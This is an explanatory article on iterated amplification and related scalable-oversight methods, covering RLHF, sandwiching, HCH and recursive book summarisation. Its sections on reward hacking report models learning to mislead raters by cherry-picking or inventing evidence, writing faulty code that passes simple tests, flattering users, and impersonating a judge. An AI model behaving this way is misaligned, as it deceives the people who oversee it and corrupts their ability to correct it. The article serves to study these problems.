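# Iterated amplification and related methods for scaling human oversight of language models

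## Why does human feedback run out, and what could extend it?

Developers shape language models largely through people's judgements of their output, and those judgements become less reliable as the output gets longer, more specialised or more plentiful. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the model then trains on the combined answer. Related methods address the same problem by having models criticise each other's work, argue before a judge, or do the judging themselves.

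### Training signals and human feedback

A training signal, such as a label, comparison or reward, indicates which of a model's outputs are better during training. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that somebody or something has to produce this signal, which textbook machine learning usually takes as given. A wrong signal can train the model to behave in ways nobody wanted.

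A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. In the simplest version, people write example answers, known as demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses of imitation. The training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones.

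Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary includes that he met the girl a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary omits how they met but includes that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. A rater reads the post, which is under 200 words, and picks the better summary. Raters can reasonably differ on a pair like this. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

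The comparisons then train a second model, the reward model, which gives any summary a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts the rater's choice:

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model has learned nothing about text very unlike the summaries it trained on. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to the ones the Reddit users had written in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was fine-tuned on demonstrations alone.

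A rater in this scheme only has to recognise a good summary, not write one. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks into three groups by the kind of training signal available. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, such as a program that counts the score in a game of Go or checks that a list is in order. Others need a human signal, such as a person labelling an image or judging whether a car is driving well. The third group is beyond human scale. One person cannot design a city's transit system, or reliably judge a finished design. Outcomes sometimes provide a signal later, as when economic growth shows whether a policy worked, but a model cannot learn much from a signal that takes years to arrive.

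### Where people's judgement fails

Whether a task lies within human scale depends partly on the rater. The most obvious obstacle is length. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Raters also struggle with much shorter material. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters were given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument to help them choose. They had three minutes to pick the right answer and were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

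Other tasks need knowledge the rater lacks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and have a model build it. They know what they meant, but reviewing a large codebase takes expertise. Specialists can fill the gap, but they are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an expert oncologist's labelling fee at up to $500 an hour. Specialists may also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which covers AI answers about mental health, traces disagreement among certified experts to differing clinical philosophies. If that is right, averaging their ratings hides a dispute about what a good answer is.

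Human feedback is also limited by the number of judgements training requires. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours to collect 64,832 comparisons of summaries, none much longer than a couple of sentences. If each comparison had taken an hour of the oncologist's time, the same number would have cost over $32 million. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if people could judge whether any single action was acceptable, judging every action would be too expensive in training and even more expensive in deployment. Checking only a sample of actions shows how a model behaves on average but can miss rare failures.

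More money would ease some of these problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care, which it classes as tractable, from tasks that people evaluate badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. Problems of length and volume are mostly tractable, since developers can pay for more hours of evaluation. Missing expertise is harder to fix, and hiring can't solve it once a model knows more than the best specialist available.

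### Reward hacking

A judge who made random errors would only slow training down. Systematic errors do more damage because training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that the judge consistently overrates. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in it, without doing the task better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing few messes and can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

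Stiennon and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They optimised a series of models increasingly hard against one reward model and asked people to rate the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the summaries got worse and the raters could still see it, but the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' judgments.

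In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved the models' answers more often after ordinary RLHF, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the answers were hardly more correct. On the reading task, in the version whose reward model imitated human verdicts on such answers, raters accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate on that task rose to 58.5%, worse than chance. Although nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception, the models had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passage or invent it. On the programming task, they learned to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a rater was likely to try. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the raters worked under a time limit, so the exact figures are specific to that experiment.

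According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this behaviour. The model had done well in standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

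The problem remains when a model replaces the person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the plain version, the reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained remarks impersonating the judge or another participant.

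### Scalable oversight, and whether judging is easier than doing

The term "scalable oversight" comes from Amodei and colleagues, and it originally referred to the problem of getting good behaviour from a few human judgements that take a lot of effort and many that take little. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside a stray phone. The designer knows how to settle doubtful cases, by asking people whether they have lost anything, but cannot ask every time. The true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but training has to rely on something easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

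By 2022 the emphasis had moved to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem this way. This is harder than the original version, in which somebody could always give the right verdict if asked.

Most proposals for extending human feedback assume that judging work is easier than doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states explicitly that, for many tasks worth solving, evaluating an outcome is assumed to take less effort or insight than producing the right behaviour. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. The essay also gives cases where checking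 is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception. Answering "yes" takes no effort, but judging whether that answer is correct can require solving the whole problem. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. Later results from Wen and colleagues are evidence against relying on explanations. Their models gave an argument with each answer to the reading questions, and RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more persuasive.

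A more promising version gives the judge help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) considered a person reviewing a codebase written by a model. Finding the bugs is hard, but if a second model points to a line and supplies an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the fault fairly quickly. The review then depends on the helper, which may miss bugs. On harder tasks, the person may be unable to check the helper's own work, and Leike called knowing when to trust it a core open part of the problem.

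### Testing a method before anyone depends on it

Once models surpass every expert, nobody will be able to check directly whether an oversight method has worked. Sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, lets researchers test oversight methods now, using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with much outdated and mistaken material. Participants with no medical training try to get only sound advice from the model, using any technique they like except consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts join only once the participants are satisfied, and compare the result with what the same model does under the experts' own careful supervision.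 If the participants' result falls short, the researchers revise the technique and run the test again, aiming for one that would have succeeded at the first attempt with no expert to correct it.

Simpler versions use an answer key instead of experts, and some put participants at a disadvantage with a time limit. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Researchers also need to check that participants are less able than the model. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five, one person did so well without help (84% and 89% correct, against 57% and 49% for the others) that they left that person's results out, because the design requires participants who do worse than the model. The design also works only within the limits of human expertise, as Leike noted, since it needs experts whom the researchers can trust.

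These tests depend on ground truth, the known correct answer. Researchers usually keep it out of the training they are studying and use it only to score the outcome because, as Kenton and colleagues explain, a developer who had such labels would train on them directly and not need a weaker judge.

A common score for the result is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced in experiments where a weak model supervised a stronger one:

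PGR = (performance with the method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

The ceiling is the performance of the strong model after training on ground truth. A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. In one mathematics test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4%, the strong model trained on its labels scored 16.8%, and the ceiling was 19.6%. The method gained 5.4 of a possible 8.2 points, a PGR of about 66%. Some papers, including *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), use errors instead of scores in the same ratio, which only reverses the subtractions.

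Kenton and colleagues report that debate training recovered 45% of the gap, but the gap was only 4.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, with a ceiling of 77.3%. Their baseline was the same strong model trained by a rival method, whereas Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own performance, so the two kinds of PGR do not measure the same thing. A model can also exceed the ceiling, as the best variant in the 2025 mathematics test did when it scored 21.8%, a PGR of 127%.

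Methods for extending human judgement differ largely in how they handle four trade-offs. A method may automate nearly all of the human work, or it may leave a person to judge every answer with some assistance. It may work on tasks far harder than a person could judge alone, or only slightly harder. It also relies to some degree on the model's prior, meaning what the model knows and tends to answer before the method is used to train it, and may reinforce any mistakes in that prior. Finally, it uses computation, because every subquestion, critique or round of argument requires at least one more call to a model.

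## How does iterated amplification train a model?

Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification gets better answers than a single call to the current model would, usually through extra calls and some human coordination. Distillation then trains the model to give those better answers directly. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates the cycle with a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a model to do an assistant's work roughly as H would. H then serves a client with the help of many copies of the model. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. The team does better work than H could alone, but it is slow and takes a lot of resources to run. A new model is therefore trained to reproduce the team's output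 in a single step. Copies of the new model then join H in a stronger team, and the cycle repeats.

Cotra attributes this indirect approach to a trade-off between ability and safety. A model rewarded for the eventual consequences of its actions can discover strategies that no person would think of, but even a small error in the reward could lead to disastrous behaviour. Imitating people is less risky, but it limits the model to roughly what people can do. Iterated amplification is meant to get past that limit while using only imitation, or a similarly cautious method, in each training step. This leaves open whether the person's intentions are preserved over many such steps.

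A round is also useful only if it improves the system overall. If amplification raises the system's ability by a, and distillation lowers it by d because the trained model is an imperfect copy, then a must be greater than d (Nguyen, 2020, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*).

### The training procedure

In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, the model, X, learns to answer questions. H is a human expert, and Amplify^H(X) stands for H working with several copies of X. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help to answer it, and a copy of X replies with A₁. H reads the reply and writes Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions, k. Finally, H writes an answer, A. The exchange leaves a transcript:

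τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

X then learns to predict A from Q alone, without the subquestions.

Suppose Q asks which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H might ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each, and then weigh the replies. The team does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from their answer. The copies can also work one after another, so a later subquestion can build on an earlier reply.

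X needs far more examples than a person could produce this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to predict what H would do, meaning which subquestion H would ask next and what answer H would give after reading the replies. They expect H′ to need much less data than X, because H′ only has to learn how to divide a question and combine the replies. Four processes run in parallel:

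1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict each of H's decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. This team is Amplify^H′(X), and the system stores each question with the team's final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

H has to keep supplying transcripts throughout training because X's replies keep changing. X's early replies are mostly nonsense, and a predictor trained only on those would never learn what H does with a useful reply.

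Cotra's example starts with a model that already works almost as well as a person. This starting point is not essential, and a reader's comment on the post calls it misleading. In the 2018 version, X starts by answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can only answer questions easy enough to answer alone. At first, Amplify^H(X) is therefore little more than H. X learns to copy those easy answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X now answers correctly, and X learns the answers to the harder questions too. H's role gradually shifts from answering questions to coordinating copies of X, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very capable X could eventually take over some of the coordination, such as proposing subquestions.

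The researchers describe X as chasing a moving target, because it trains to match Amplify^H′(X), a team partly made of copies of X that improves whenever X does. They found that on questions of any given depth, meaning the number of times a question has to be split before the pieces are trivial, X is less accurate than the team it imitates. The team is slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X is on the current level, because it needs several correct replies from X to get one deeper question right. If X were right 99% of the time and the team needed two replies, with independent errors, both replies would be right about 98% of the time. To make the target steadier, the researchers built the team from a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

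Each example involves only one level of decomposition. H′ splits the question, and the copies of X answer the pieces without splitting them again. They can do this because X learned to answer questions of that size earlier in training. Splitting the pieces repeatedly until they were simple enough to answer without that training would take much more computation. If each question led to three subquestions, five levels of splitting would produce 243 questions at the lowest level, whereas one level produces three, however hard the original question is.

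The procedure also has no pause between rounds. In a comment that Nguyen reproduces, Christiano explained that iteration should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long.

### A worked example

One of the tasks in the 2018 experiment was to compute high powers of a permutation, a rule that rearranges a set of items. Take a permutation σ that moves the numbers 1 to 8 around a loop:

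1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1

Applying σ once to 1 gives 4, so σ(1) = 4. Applying it twice gives 7, so σ²(1) = 7. The problem is to find σ⁴⁵(1), the number reached after 45 steps from 1.

In place of a human, Christiano and colleagues used a short program that splits such questions by halving the power:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

The program can look up a single step of σ and always gets the right answer. All other subquestions go to X. If training took place in tidy rounds, it would go like this:

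| Round | Powers X learns | Example | How the team finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | σ²(1) = 7 | Looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 7 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | σ⁵(1) = 5 | X gives σ²(1) = 7 and σ²(7) = 8; looks up σ(8) = 5 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | σ¹¹(1) = 2 | X gives σ⁵(1) = 5 and σ⁵(5) = 7; looks up σ(7) = 2 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | σ²²(1) = 3 | X gives σ¹¹(1) = 2 and σ¹¹(2) = 3 |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | σ⁴⁵(1) = 5 | X gives σ²²(1) = 3 and σ²²(3) = 8; looks up σ(8) = 5 |

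In the first round, the team needs no help from X. In the fifth, it asks X two questions and answers a third with a look-up, whereas working through every level from scratch would take 45 look-ups. After the fifth round, X can answer the original question in one call.

Errors also spread up the table, because nothing in the procedure compares X's answers with the truth. If X wrongly answered 2 instead of 7 when the team asked for σ⁵(5) in the third round, the team would look up σ(2) and conclude that σ¹¹(1) is 8. X would then train on that wrong answer and give it to the team in the fourth round.

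In the real experiment, X practised powers of all sizes together, and the low powers became reliable first. This only works if easy questions come up often enough. If every power from 2 to 63 were equally likely, squares and cubes would make up about 3% of the questions. Christiano and colleagues instead made each of the five ranges in the table equally likely, which raised their share to 20%. On real tasks, the designer would have to predict which subquestions people will ask and make sure X practises them too.

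X can find its answers by methods other than halving. In this example, every eight steps lead back to the start, so σ⁴⁵(1) equals σ⁵(1), and a network could learn this kind of shortcut from the question-answer pairs. In general, Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to work differently from the decomposition. They consider this important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

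### The five tasks and the results

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computational tasks. In each, X received a set of facts, called the context, and questions about it. The decomposer could only look up individual facts from the context. This imitates situations where the relevant material, such as a hundred-page design document, is too long for the person to read in full.

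| Task | Question | One step of decomposition | Queries to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Ask for half the power, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | Look up the definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
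| Union find | What label does the group of connected points containing x have? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links separate two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The shortest path task shows that amplification can involve more than splitting a question into smaller ones. To find the first point on a path, the decomposer starts by asking X for that point. It then gets an alternative, either by asking X again or by choosing a random neighbour of the starting point. If both suggestions are neighbours of the starting point, it asks X for their distances and keeps the one closer to the destination. X's first guesses are poor, but choosing the better of two gives X a slightly better answer to learn from.

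When replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, the decomposer could return a question mark instead of an answer. Problems started with 8 elements and grew to 64, getting larger whenever X matched at least 85% of the team's answers, not counting the question marks. The researchers used the true answers only to score the result.

The researchers compared X with a model that learned the same tasks from correct answers (ordinary supervised learning). X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. OpenAI said in its announcement that the aim was to match supervised learning while using less information, not to beat it. Before the experiment, it was not obvious that the training would be stable, because X was learning from answers that copies of X had helped to produce.

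Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the decomposer. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ and the copies of X generated them, so an outside expert had less to provide. This reduction would matter a great deal if the expert were a person. It is probably larger here than it would be elsewhere, because each decomposition followed a simple fixed rule that H′ could learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries, and imitating a real person's decompositions might require a high-quality language model.

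Computation per question roughly doubled, because generating the data took about as much computation as training on it. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′ to generate, and X then trained on it about ten times. The researchers ran generation and training in parallel, so the extra computation did not make training take longer. They also had X process each context once and reuse the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

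No person took part in the experiment. Christiano and colleagues state that their results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. They also chose tasks with known answers, which made the results easy to check, although the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the answers. The look-ups also made the tasks easier, because every chain of subquestions ended in a fact that was certain to be right. A person assessing a transit system would rarely have facts this certain.

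### What it takes from AlphaGo Zero, and what it lacks

The training loop closely resembles expert iteration, a method that had already worked in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber's *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* introduced the method in May 2017. It splits learning into planning and generalisation. A tree search produces strong plans by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves. A neural network learns to generalise from those plans and then guides the next search, which produces stronger plans.

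DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* that October, uses a similar loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that looks at a board position and produces two things. One is a set of probabilities, p, for the possible moves. The other is an estimate, v, of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, which produce a better set of probabilities, π. The program plays against itself this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

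l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The term with π and p penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the last term penalises large values in the network's parameters, θ. The updated network guides the next round of games.

In the terms of iterated amplification, the search amplifies the network and training distils the search back into it. Silver and colleagues report that after 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, choosing whichever move it rated most probable, scored 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The network alone was still a strong player, within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. But a developer who used only the distilled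 model would lose a large part of the program's strength, even after the network had trained on the search's results for weeks.

The main difference is that the rules of Go determine who wins, so even a game between two weak players gives the network a correct result to learn from. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. In the transit example, H decides how much risk is acceptable and how to balance present costs against future ones, and X is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the facts. OpenAI described expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one from scratch.

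This allows the method to apply to tasks that nobody can score, but it is also a weakness. If H consistently overrates cheap designs, X will learn to do the same, and no final result will correct either of them. In the discussion below his *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

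In the post, Christiano was optimistic about the analogy. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly applies a procedure that improves its play, until the procedure stops helping. If researchers could find a procedure that makes a model more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what its users want, they could apply it repeatedly to get a powerful, aligned model. Christiano did not think that searching for ways to achieve some simple goal in the real world would keep a model aligned, but he suggested that letting a well-meaning model think for longer might.

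### HCH

Iterated amplification also has a theoretical end point, which Christiano called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* gives a deliberately circular definition. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine.

HCH is easier to picture one level at a time. At level 0, Hugh answers alone. At level 1, Hugh can put subquestions to copies of himself who work alone. At level 2, those copies have helpers of their own. HCH is what the answers approach as the number of levels grows without limit. If each person consults two others, level 1 involves 3 people, level 2 involves 7, and level 10 involves 2,047. The quality of the answers depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think.

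It also depends on Hugh's strategy. If every copy passed the question on unchanged, no one would ever answer it. A workable strategy is to answer simple questions directly and split harder ones into simpler ones. If a chain of questions can lead back to where it started, more than one set of answers may fit the definition. One such set might consist of a message so persuasive that everyone who receives it repeats it.

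In the permutation example, the decomposer takes Hugh's role, and HCH is the complete tree that reaches σ⁴⁵(1) through 45 look-ups. This tree is small enough to run, and its answer is always right. For most questions of interest, HCH would be too large to run. Nguyen gives this as the reason for including distillation, which lets a single model stand in for whole branches of the tree.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitation would produce a model equivalent to HCH only if the model predicted perfectly on every possible input, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is still useful for analysis because it separates the question of whether an enormous tree of people would give good and safe answers from the question of whether a real model trained this way would resemble the tree.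 Some problems may need a sudden insight that no arrangement of people passing notes can reproduce, in which case neither the tree nor a model that imitates it would solve them.

### Training by imitation and training by reward

HCH is the limit only of imitative amplification, in which X learns to produce the same answer as Amplify^H(X). Hubinger distinguishes this from approval-based amplification, in which X proposes an answer and Amplify^H(X) rates it. With imitation, H and the copies of X would write their own comparison of the two transit designs, and X would learn to write one like it. With approval, X would write the comparison. H would ask copies of X to check the cost estimates and look for missing risks, then rate the comparison, and X would learn to maximise that rating.

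Training X on approval has some practical advantages over imitation. If judging is easier than doing, X may learn more from each of the team's judgements than from an example to imitate. X can also produce ideas that no person would have had, provided that the team can recognize their value, whereas imitation trains X only on answers that H and the copies could write.

The drawback is that X is rewarded for convincing the team. Wen and colleagues' results show that this can lead to misleading answers when the judge is a person working alone. A team that includes copies of X should be harder to fool, but the reward also encourages X to find whatever the team fails to notice. Hubinger points out that bad ideas would expose the problem if they soon failed in practice. If they took years to fail, approval-based training might look better than imitation for a long time without being better.

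The theoretical limit also changes. HCH consists entirely of people, but with approval, each person in the tree consults a model trained to please that person, who was in turn consulting an earlier model trained to please somebody else, and so on. Predicting what such a tree would do means predicting the behaviour of all those models, and Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that the result would be safe. The limit can be HCH again if H rates each answer by how close it is to the one H would have given before seeing it, but X then gets no credit for ideas that H would not have had.

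Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, also trains the model with a reward. It works like RLHF, except that people judge the model's behaviour with help from previously trained models. Hubinger treats this as amplification with reward modelling as the distillation step. A learned reward can cover a long series of actions, whereas approval applies to one answer at a time. The model can therefore learn strategies that are rewarded only later, and it can also learn to manipulate people over a longer period.

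One of Hubinger's proposals mixes the two kinds of training. X learns partly by imitating the team and partly from a reward for how well the team performs when it uses X's answers. The balance can shift during training. If imitation dominates at the end, the limit is HCH, and if the reward dominates, the limit is whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

Christiano and colleagues tested only imitation, although they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from Amplify^H(X). In a comment that Nguyen quotes, Christiano called maximising the overseer's approval "my preferred approach to distillation". The overseer in that comment is a human working with an AI, because Christiano did not expect a person alone to understand what the model was doing.

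## Can hard tasks be divided into parts that are answered separately?

Iterated amplification can only reach tasks beyond a person's judgement if answers to parts of a question help answer the whole. HCH, the imagined tree of people, also depends on this. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of the current model, X, to perform better than a single copy. The division can be inefficient, as long as the answers to the subquestions help at all.

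### What the assumption requires

In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues break the choice between the two designs into several levels of questions. Comparing usefulness leads to questions about which routes and groups of passengers each design serves, how many people use transit now, and how often each system would be out of service. Comparing costs leads to questions about what similar projects cost, how this one differs, and what interest the city would pay on its debt. A person can check the answers to some of the lowest-level questions, such as what a similar project cost.

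One round of training needs only a slight improvement, but reaching tasks far beyond human judgement requires a further improvement in every round, using replies from an imperfect model. The person also has to notice when the parts leave out something that the whole question depends on. If nobody asks about flooding, the verdict on the two transit systems could be wrong even if every reply about them is correct.

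The main argument for the assumption is that organisations often do better than individuals. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so there are no office politics or conflicting interests to manage. But employees share years of background and can ask each other what a question means, while a copy that sees only a subquestion has to rely on the information in it. The 2018 experiments could not show whether this matters, because a program with fixed rules divided the tasks.

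### Summaries of whole novels

The main test with human feedback came three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of its own summaries until only one summary was left.

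| Level | What the model reads | Tasks in a typical book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 and above | 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | A few | 384 tokens |

At each step, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it a rough account of what had happened so far. The same model wrote the summaries at every level.

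People supervised single points, or nodes, in this tree. The researchers used their best existing model to produce the input for a node, and a labeller then either wrote a summary of that input or chose the better of two summaries by the model. The researchers trained the model first on the written summaries and then, by RLHF, on the comparisons. The reward for one node had no effect on any other. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had read. Above level 0, this text consisted of other summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake in an earlier one.

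Wu and colleagues estimate that labelling without this help would have taken over 50 times as long per data point. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, compared with about a quarter of an hour for a single node. The saving comes from labelling only a few nodes in each book. Writing all 200 of the lowest-level summaries by hand, at the measured 6.5 minutes each, would take more than 21 hours, longer than reading the book. The model has to fill in the rest of the tree, and it did this fairly well. Models trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree.

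The researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. Wu and colleagues describe this as matching human quality for about 5% of books, but on average the models' summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

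Although the average was low, this result is some of the best evidence that supervising parts of a task can improve the whole. The labellers who compared summaries during training had not read the books. People who had read them still preferred summaries from the largest model trained on those comparisons to summaries from a model of the same size trained only on written examples. This may be partly because the model trained on comparisons had more training data.

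The summaries also relied on what GPT-3 had learned in training. When the researchers renamed Voldemort in *Harry Potter*, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A reader who knew only the summary might not notice either mistake.

Wu and colleagues also encountered a problem they call auto-induced distributional shift. The model was trained to summarise text written by an earlier version of itself, but in use it had to summarise its own summaries, which differed from anything it had trained on. Each round of training changed its summaries again, and so changed the input to the levels above. The problem was worse near the top of the tree and towards the end of a book. The researchers did not measure the size of the problem, but they found that further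 training on passages usually improved the summaries one level up.

Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so their comparisons became noisier if training moved up the tree too early. The last model the researchers trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they could not establish why. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step because errors accumulated from one level of the tree to the next.

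### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought tested decomposition with people rather than a trained model. In its approach, called factored cognition, people solve a problem in small pieces and nobody sees much of the whole. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, the US college admissions test. A participant typically had 90 seconds to answer a subquestion or divide it further.

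A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The participants finished only a few questions, although Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. The short time limits also made people frantic, so Ought planned to limit how much text they could pass on instead. It also added "oracles", participants with full background information who could answer the less interesting subquestions directly.

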